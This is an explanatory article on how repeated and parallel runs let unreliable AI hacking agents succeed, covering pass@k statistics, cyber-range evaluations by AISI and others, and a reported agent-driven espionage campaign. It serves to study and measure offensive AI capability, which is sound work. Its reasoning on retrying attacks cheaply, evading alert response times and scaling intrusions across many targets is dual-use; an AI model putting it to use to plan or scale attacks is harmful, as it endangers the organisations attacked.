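# Repeated and parallel runs of AI hacking agents: how far they make up for unreliability

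## Why a hacking agent that usually fails can still matter

A hacking agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so it can pursue a break-in or exploit a flaw over many steps without a human choosing each one. Security researchers build such agents to find weaknesses and to measure what AI models can do, and criminals and state-linked groups now use them as well. Published measurements mostly report a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reached its goal. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, argues that a model with a low success rate may have the ability but express it inconsistently, whereas a person who fails the same exam 49 times out of 50 usually does not know the subject. An attacker whose agent succeeds in only 2% of runs can therefore keep trying if each attempt costs a few dollars. How much this matters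 depends on what the attempts really cost and on what happens to the target after a failed one.

### What a run is

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, describe the agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads the record of what has happened so far and produces an action, usually a command. The surrounding software executes the command and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or hits a limit, which may be a number of rounds or a token budget (a cap on how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments called tokens). The whole process, starting from an empty record, is one run, or attempt. The outer loop wipes the record and starts another run. An agent that tries a second password after the first fails is therefore still in its first run. The per-run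 success rate, usually written *p*, is the probability that a single run reaches the goal on a given target.

Most of what researchers know about *p* comes from practice targets. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security exercise in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a file, a program or a small web server. One of the sets that Wei and colleagues used comes from a competition for high-school students, while others are too hard even for professionals. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range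 had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

A live target is a working system with real users and perhaps a security team. Evaluators can rebuild a CTF or a range before every run, but nobody resets a live network for an attacker between attempts.

### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one using those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, because rounding errors in the hardware and the way a server groups requests together can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan,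 Lim and colleagues, 2025) also attributes variation to the behaviour of outside services that an agent calls on, and to the design of the scoring, which can give equally good runs different scores.

Small differences between runs can grow until they decide whether an agent solves a task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of software bugs, with ten runs per task for each configuration. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. The gap then widens because each new token depends on everything before it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put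 its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Those were coding agents, and the size of the effect may well be different in hacking. But the mechanism is general, and it has more chances to operate in long tasks with many choices. In one case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model's runs at the same task scored anywhere from 0% to 68% of the available points, even though the software was reset to an identical state before each run. An attack on a network involves at least as many early choices, such as which machine to examine first or which odd result to follow up.

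### Three things that "trying again" can mean

An operator can run the agent repeatedly on one target, starting afresh after each failure. This takes only as many runs as the job needs, and the operator can change something between them. Wei and colleagues describe having the model rewrite its own starting instructions based on the last failed run. Running in sequence takes time, however, and if the target keeps traces of what has happened to it, every run after the first starts on a system that earlier runs have already disturbed.

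Running several agents on one target at once is faster than running them in sequence, but the operator also pays for the runs still under way when one succeeds. If the target is a file, each agent has its own copy, and the result is the same as with sequential runs. On a single live server, the agents may interfere with one another, and all their noise arrives together. How independent the runs are depends on the software. In ARTEX, an open-source framework that works with the operator's choice of language model, planner and worker agents keep what they have learned in a shared graph, which makes them closer to one large run than to a batch of independent ones.

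When an agent makes one attempt on each of many targets, its success rate doesn't show whether trying again would help. Suppose an agent gets into 2% of a thousand organisations. If it has a one-in-fifty chance against any organisation, a second pass over the remaining 980 would get it into about twenty more. If it always gets into organisations with one particular unpatched flaw, and only those, a second pass would gain nothing.

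Real campaigns combine these. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The security company CrowdStrike links the group to China and calls it Vapor Panda. When one route into an organisation failed, the agents tried another, and a human operator stepped in at decision points, so the campaign was not simply one attempt per target. It also has no usable success rate, because the counts of compromised organisations differ so widely. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, which implies a rate under 5%. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives the company's wider count of about 140, which implies about 70% but includes intrusions that the company infers with moderate confidence. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns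 of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 30 November that agent frameworks don't change attackers' techniques but increase both the number of organisations attacked and the variety of paths tried.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about an agent that usually fails rests on five claims:

1. An attempt is cheap.
2. Attempts do not all fail for the same reason.
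3. The operator can recognise a success.
4. A failure leaves the target, or another like it, open to attack.
5. One success is enough.

If all five hold, a defender can use a low *p* to estimate how much time and money the attacker will need, but has little other reason to find it reassuring. Any of the five can also be false or only partly true.

Attempts on practice targets are clearly cheap. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code on a set of CTFs that human participants with 2025 chatbots had mostly struggled with. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Ranges cost more, but The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a test of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6,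 $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Live intrusions can be far longer. In one by Vapor Panda, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. An attempt also stops being cheap if a skilled person has to supervise it, or if the cost includes losses from getting caught.

Repetition helps only where failure is partly a matter of luck. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five attempts, a large gain that still left 47% unsolved. An agent that lacks a skill the task requires will keep failing however many times it runs, and so will any agent facing a target with no flaw it can reach. For this reason, Irregular treats a task that a model has never solved as different in kind from one it solves 1% of the time. But a claim that a model has never solved a task should state how much was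 spent trying, because failure after $10,000 of computation is much better evidence of inability than failure after $2.

A verifier is anything that shows the operator that a run has worked. Wei and colleagues think hacking is unusually well supplied with verifiers, because a successful attack tends to give the attacker new access or a secret they couldn't read before. This holds for a captured flag or a decrypted file, but less so for an agent that reports flaws in a program, because somebody may have to check whether each flaw is real, and a thousand runs can produce a great many reports. Defenders can also mislead the operator with honeypots, which are decoy systems that can make a failed attack look successful, for example by accepting a stolen login. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) notes that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the current frameworks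 to enter honeypots by mistake.

An attacker analysing a program on a private machine can start over as often as money allows. A login page that locks accounts after several wrong guesses is harder to retry because it is a stateful target, one that keeps the effects of earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues allow exactly one run against stateful targets in their formal model. That seems too strict for much of the internet, where, as Irregular points out, a failed attack can leave the system unchanged and still vulnerable. It can even make the system easier to attack. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. An attacker who does not care whom to rob can also fail against one victim and try similar ones, until the vendor's patch reaches all of them or few are left.

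One success is enough for somebody who wants to steal a database, but not for somebody who needs a particular network on a particular day or has to stay inside it unnoticed for months. What an evaluator counts as success may also be only half of a real intruder's work. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, the agent had to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the narrowness of that goal among AISI's own caveats.

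### Who the argument fits

Irregular distinguishes two threat models, and the five premises fit one of them much better than the other.

In the first, an actor attacks many systems, most of them poorly defended, and can tolerate failing against most of them. Irregular has in mind groups with limited resources and no state backing. They can try the same system several times. Attribution is difficult, so failure seldom has consequences, and defenders must pick out the real threat from a mass of failed attempts and ordinary traffic. Such an actor is limited mainly by money, so Irregular wants evaluators to report the expected cost per success (total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of successes) alongside the success rate. Help Net Security reports a related worry from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. He argues that skilled attackers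 used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, so everybody else faced only automated scanning, but that cheap computation extends this close attention to everybody else.

The other threat model is a skilled actor, often a state or a group aligned with one, who targets one specific live system where detection would be serious. A failed attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to harden the system or close that path for good, and it may also cause legal and political trouble. Such an actor may have only a few attempts, so a low cost per run helps little. The agent needs a very high probability of succeeding within those few attempts.

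Irregular considers the wide net the more important case for AI evaluation. It argues that expert attackers with ample resources already exist, whereas complex attacks at scale by people who previously could not mount them would be new. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the two cases describe kinds of campaign more than kinds of attacker. Vapor Panda, an espionage group whose targets included foreign ministries, also cast a wide net.

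Monitoring limits an attacker to a few tries only if somebody acts on the alert before the run is over. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI considers ARTEX's traffic noisy enough that it may trigger alerts, but so fast that defenders have little time to respond. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

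Per-run reliability has risen sharply in 2026. In results AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Retrying therefore now matters most for cheaper models, for harder targets (most of the Medium and Hard challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* remained unsolved) and for networks with human defenders, which Zero Energy lacked.

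## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of reaching its goal every time it runs on a given target, and the outcome of one run has no effect on the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p, two runs both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run succeeds. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k runs pass@k, so for a single target

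pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30% chance of success per run fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

The mean number of runs needed for the first success, N, is 1/p. The operator always makes one run and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the starting point, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N. At p = 0.05 the mean is 20 runs, but 20 runs give only a 64% chance of success, because a few very long unlucky sequences pull the mean up. For at least a 95% chance, the operator needs k runs such that (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.05, which means k ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p). For p = 0.05 that is 59 runs. When p is small, the required number is approximately 3/p.

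| Per-run success rate | Success within 10 runs | Mean runs to first success | Runs for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 97.2% | 3.3 | 9 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 20 | 59 |
| 2% | 18.3% | 50 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

An agent that is half as reliable needs roughly twice as many runs, as long as the two assumptions hold.

The formula's independence assumption concerns repeated runs on the same target. If an agent always fails because the target has no flaw it can reach, its runs are still independent, with *p* = 0. Runs are not independent when they share something that varies, such as an outage at the model's provider that ruins ten runs launched on the same morning. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) points out that restoring the original prompt and files before each attempt only keeps the agent's input the same. The provider may still have changed the model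 between attempts. The formula also doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such methods because *p* then changes from one attempt to the next.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has only a record of some runs. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run each task five times and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, made more attempts than they strictly needed: 200 per programming problem, for values of k up to 100. For each problem they then calculated

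1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of recorded runs, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks.

If an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting 0.3 into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

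Choosing five different runs means drawing from the record without replacement. After one failure is drawn, six of the remaining nine runs are failures, then five of eight, so the chance of drawing only failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6. The simple formula, by contrast, is equivalent to drawing with replacement, so the chance of a failure stays at 7/10 and one recorded failure can count several times.

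Any five different runs in the record were separate attempts, so the probability that all five failed is (1 − p)^5. This is true of every selection of five runs, so the expected proportion of selections in which all five failed is also (1 − p)^5. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would give the right answer on average over many repeats of the whole evaluation.

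The simple formula underestimates pass@k on average because errors in the measured success rate do not cancel out. Suppose the true *p* is 0.3, so the true pass@5 is 83%. If ten runs produce one success, two fewer than expected, the formula gives 41%, which is 42 points too low. If they produce five successes, two more than expected, it gives 97%, only 14 points too high. Averaged over many sets of ten runs, the formula gives about 76%. More runs shrink the gap, but Chen and colleagues found that a small gap remained even when the number of runs was more than five times k.

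The unbiased estimate of 92% for the task with three successes can still be wrong. If the task's *p* really is 0.3, the simple formula is exactly right and the unbiased estimator is more than eight points too high. The estimator is also very coarse for a single task. With only seven failures, it gives 100% for every k from eight upwards, because any eight of the runs must include a success. It is therefore useful mainly as an average over many tasks. It also needs at least k runs of each task, so ten runs cannot yield a direct estimate of pass@100.

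### When every run has to succeed

The opposite measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request properly every time. For a fixed *p* it equals p^k, and the matching estimator from a record of runs is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections that contain only successes. The same 3 successes in 10 runs give very different numbers under the two measures:

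| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 53% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 0% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry freely and needs only one success, while pass^k better fits an attacker whose plan fails if any of several operations fails.

The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated colleague, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and Grok 4.7 in 36.5%. But Grok solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 88%), while Sol solved only 14 (56%). Sol solved five tasks on all eight attempts, and Grok solved none that consistently. With 25 tasks these differences are uncertain, and Rupawalla treats the models' averages on this part of the test as too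 close to separate. The reversal is still large enough to show that an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to what it will achieve in eight attempts.

The best settings for an agent depend on how many attempts it gets. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. An evaluator who tunes an agent for single attempts may therefore underestimate what it can do in a hundred.

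### Why an average success rate cannot be extrapolated

Benchmarks usually report one success rate averaged over many tasks. Putting that average into the formula can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because success rates may differ between tasks. Suppose an agent averages 30% on ten tasks. If each task has *p* = 0.3, pass@10 is 97%. If the agent always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, pass@10 and pass@1,000 are both 30%.

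The correct pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across the tasks, using each task's own *p*. Putting the average *p* into the formula instead gives too high a value whenever the tasks differ in difficulty and k is more than one. That simpler calculation is therefore an upper limit on what retries can achieve, while the equivalent calculation for pass^k gives a lower limit.

Real sets of tasks tend to lie between the two extremes. Three example problems in the Codex paper had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt, an average of 36%. If all three had that average rate, ten attempts at each would be expected to solve 99% of them. With the actual rates, the expected share is 63%. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 2 attempts on the easiest problem, 17 on the middle one and 598 on the hardest.

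A second round of attempts adds less when tasks vary in difficulty, because the tasks left unsolved are mostly hard. In an example from Huang, half the tasks have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.1. The first round solves half the tasks, mostly easy ones, so nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard. Although the agent is as good as it was in the first round, the second round solves only 18% of the remainder, for a total of 59%. If every task had *p* = 0.5, the second round would solve half the remainder, for a total of 75%.

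Huang also reanalysed published runs of a coding agent on 500 software bugs. One attempt solved 59.7% of them, two solved 66.1%, three 68.5% and four 70.0%. The second attempt therefore fixed about 16% of the bugs left by the first, the third 7% of those still left, and the fourth 5%. If every bug had the same 59.7% chance of being fixed on each attempt, four attempts would be expected to solve 97%.

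The experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues show how the spread in *p* across tasks affects both measures. The coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt and 52.9% within five solved 15.5% on all five. If *p* had been 0.344 for every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent's much lower pass@5 and much higher pass^5 would be expected if some tasks were almost certain successes and others almost certain failures.

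### Less consistent agents gain more from retries

Results from late 2026 show the same thing among current models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks that involve repair rather than attack. In each task, the agent receives a real open-source program with deliberately inserted flaws. It must find the flaws without being told what or where they are, and fix them without breaking anything else. Each agent made four independent attempts at every task.

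The four best agents were within three points of one another on pass@1, from 64.2% to 67.1%. On pass@4 they ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%. The counts behind the highest and lowest of those figures, together with a weaker and much less consistent agent, show where the difference comes from:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | Tasks solved in all 4 attempts | In 1 to 3 | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
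| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks on all four attempts than any other agent. But it had mixed results on only 44 tasks, and a retry can turn a failure into a success only on tasks with mixed results. DeepSeek's model was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single attempt and slightly ahead after four, so anyone who can make four attempts shouldn't conclude from its average alone that it is the weaker agent.

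Four attempts sort tasks only roughly. A task with *p* = 0.3 fails four times in a row 24% of the time, so the last column surely includes some tasks that further attempts would solve. It may also include tasks that a model's safety filter refused, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. The exact numbers also shouldn't be applied to hacking, where a single flaw can be enough.

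Switching to a different agent can help where repeating the same one does not. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. The three agents with the highest pass@1 together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, while the best of them alone solved 198. The *p* in the formula therefore depends on both the agent and the target, and a target that seems out of reach for one agent may be fairly easy for another.

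### How a spread of difficulty produces slow gains

As the number of attempts grows, the share of problems solved at least once often follows a regular curve. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, and had an open model make up to 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software issues. The share of issues fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That is a large gain, but if every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 97% would have been fixed after only 20. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where an equal chance on every problem would have given 86%.

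For most of the models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit the results with a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here pass@k is the average over all tasks, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each combination of model and task set. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). To halve it, the operator has to multiply the number of attempts by a fixed factor, which is about ten if b is 0.3. For a single task with *p* = 0.05, about 14 additional attempts halve the chance that every attempt has failed, and another 14 halve it again. Success on a set of tasks therefore improves far more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for one task suggests.

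*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. It uses the earlier data on 128 mathematics problems, along with data on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly tried to get AI models to answer. On each problem or request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average across them followed a power law because a minority had extremely low success rates.

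Suppose a large set of tasks has per-attempt success rates, *p*, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a task is still unsolved after *k* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which averages 1/(*k* + 1) across the set. One attempt per task therefore solves 50% of tasks, nine attempts solve 90% and 99 attempts solve 99%. Each tenfold cut in the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. If every task had *p* = 0.5 instead, seven attempts per task would solve 99%.

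After k attempts, the agent has probably solved most tasks with success rates well above 1/k, and the remaining tasks mostly have rates around 1/k or lower. Ten times as many attempts bring tasks with a tenth of the success rate within reach, so the gain depends on how many such tasks there are. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of tasks with success rate *p* near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). The even spread corresponds to b = 1. A smaller b means that more tasks have success rates near zero and that further attempts solve the remaining tasks more slowly.

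This account also explains cases that do not follow the curve. Meta's Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of very resistant requests, so its failures fell faster than any power law. The Pythia models in the experiments by Brown and colleagues solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. If *p* is exactly zero for some tasks in a set, pass@k levels off below 100%.

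The evidence on hacking covers a much shorter range of attempts. Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns on CTFs over one to ten runs. This is consistent with the tasks varying in difficulty, but the range is far too short to establish a power law.

Forecasting pass@k for many attempts from the results of a few is hard even in easier settings. The usual method draws a straight line through the early results on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues criticize this method because the points on the line come from the same runs and so share errors, some points are noisier than others, and the slope at small k may differ from the slope at large k. They instead use the counts of successes on each task to estimate how success rates are distributed across the tasks, and calculate pass@k from that distribution. They also spend more of their attempts on the hardest tasks, since the difference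 between a success rate of 0.25 and 0.75 per attempt hardly matters once an operator can try hundreds of times. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem.

Their model assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% as k grows. This assumption may be reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but it is doubtful for a set of computer systems, some of which may have no flaw that the agent can reach.

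## How success rates and pass@k shape claims about capability

The formulas for repeated attempts need a success rate, but on the hardest hacking tests evaluators have only a handful of runs from which to estimate one. Their choice of which result to report then affects what the public learns. In April 2026, AISI could accurately summarize ten runs of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with 32 attack steps, in several ways. The model was the first to finish the attack, it finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps.

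"First to finish" means that at least one run of this model succeeded and no run of any earlier model did. This is a pass@k claim, where k is the number of runs each model got. At the full budget of 100 million tokens, AISI ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each and four other models five times each. A model with a 20% chance of finishing each run would finish at least once in five runs 67% of the time, and in ten runs 89% of the time, so a few extra runs can determine which model is first to finish. They probably didn't here, because no model with five runs averaged more than 16 steps.

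The 3 of 10 is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single attempt completes the whole attack.

The average of 22 steps measures progress, which helps in comparing models that all fail, but it combines complete and incomplete runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished and averaged 16. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only a little further than Opus 4.6, and much of its lead came from its complete runs. Whether 18 steps should worry a defender depends on what the intruder has gained by then. An intruder who wants a file from one of the earlier machines may already have it, even without taking the whole network.

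AISI's chart of these averages has a shaded band showing the range from the worst run to the best. Readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error, but extra runs can never narrow this band, even though they make the average more certain.

AISI's results on expert-level CTFs also mix two kinds of measure. No model could complete these before April 2025, and Mythos Preview now succeeds 73% of the time. The first result is based on the best outcome of any attempt, and the second is an average over five runs. The change is surely large, but the two results aren't on the same scale.

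### A newer checkpoint and a second range

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. CyberScoop called the range results the clearest evidence of a jump in capability, while AISI drew the narrower lesson that a notable jump doesn't always need a new model release. Because both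 checkpoints share a product name, a success rate reported under that name alone could refer to either one.

### Zero Energy and the word "completed"

AISI builds an attack route into ranges like The Last Ones. The route is a chain of vulnerabilities that starts after the intruder has gained access to the network, so a model that fails has missed a route that exists. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, as an enterprise network with a reviewed security design and no intentionally planted route to compromise. If every model had failed on it, nobody could have been sure whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. Zero Energy also has no fixed list of steps to count, so the only possible results are success and failure.

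According to Help Net Security, the range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. The network has three separate Active Directory forests (independent groups of Windows accounts and machines, each with its own administrators) for corporate work, management and research. It also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login to any of the forests, and had to gain administrative control of the research forest.

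AISI took five months to build the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra started 12 runs and succeeded in all 11 that it completed, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the other one short.

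Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable if the goal is to measure the model, because a broken server doesn't show what the model can do. Counting it as a failure would give 11 out of 12, or 92%. Someone forecasting real operations might prefer that figure, because outages also interrupt real attacks.

Excluding interrupted runs can also bias the success rate when runs are long, and the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, successful runs take 40 hours and failed runs continue to an 80-hour limit. If there is a 1% chance of an outage each hour, 67% of the successful runs finish but only 45% of the failed ones do. The success rate among completed runs is then 60% instead of 50%. With one lost run in 12 the effect is small, but an evaluator who discards many runs should report how long each had lasted and how far the agent had got.

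An evaluator might also class a run as incomplete because the agent reached its token budget, the model refused to continue, or the agent crashed the machine it was working on. All of these runs belong in the denominator if the claim is about how often the agent succeeds.

### What a perfect score on Zero Energy covers

AISI attached many caveats to the result. Several conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run network. It had no security team, and its machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. It also had none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in real companies, which may have made it harder to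 attack than many real networks.

The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their own machine, without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI describes this as unintentionally starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

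More runs would not have reduced the effect of this mistake, because all 12 of AISI's runs tested one model on a single hardened network with the same router. Further runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate on that network, but no information about its success rate on networks whose routers were set up without the mistake.

Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. AISI therefore called its findings a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That floor applies to the models' capabilities, not to their success rate against real companies, which could fall below 100% because of defences the test left out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC,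 said the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He did think it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British enterprise networks without help. Repeated runs on a single range can't show how large that share is.

In coverage of Zero Energy, Engadget's title and The Straits Times' summary both gave the time as about five hours. That was the fastest of the 12 runs, at 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's article also gives the median, about 15 hours. Like pass@k, the fastest time improves with more runs even if the agent stays the same. It is the right figure for an operator who starts 12 runs at once and stops them all when one succeeds, but the median is a better guide for someone who starts only one.

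### What ten or twelve runs can establish

An agent that succeeds in three of ten runs could plausibly have a true success rate *p* well below or above 30%. The exact 95% confidence interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 7% to 65%. If *p* were at the lower end, three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. The calculation assumes that *p* is the same in every run and that the runs are independent.

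| Model and range | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (newer), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 100% | at least 71% |
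| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | at least 73% |

If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run counted as a failure, its lower limit would fall from 71% to about 61%.

These intervals are wide enough to make some comparisons unreliable. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and the older one in three of ten. If nine successes fell at random among 20 runs, one group of ten would lead the other by three or more about 37% of the time. The completion counts are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better on this range, although its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is more capable.

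The contrast between "first to solve" and "never solved" can be equally unreliable. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs in April and Opus 4.6 in 0 of 10. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still come from the same model about 21% of the time. The completions alone don't prove that the models differ, though Mythos Preview's higher step count makes a real difference more plausible.

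The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Help Net Security and Engadget don't report how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made, but even three would be enough for the comparison. With 12 successes and 3 failures in total, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's by luck is 1 in 455. The number of attempts does matter for estimating Sol's own success rate. Three failures in a row would be consistent with a rate as high as 63%, whereas 30 would limit it to about 10%.

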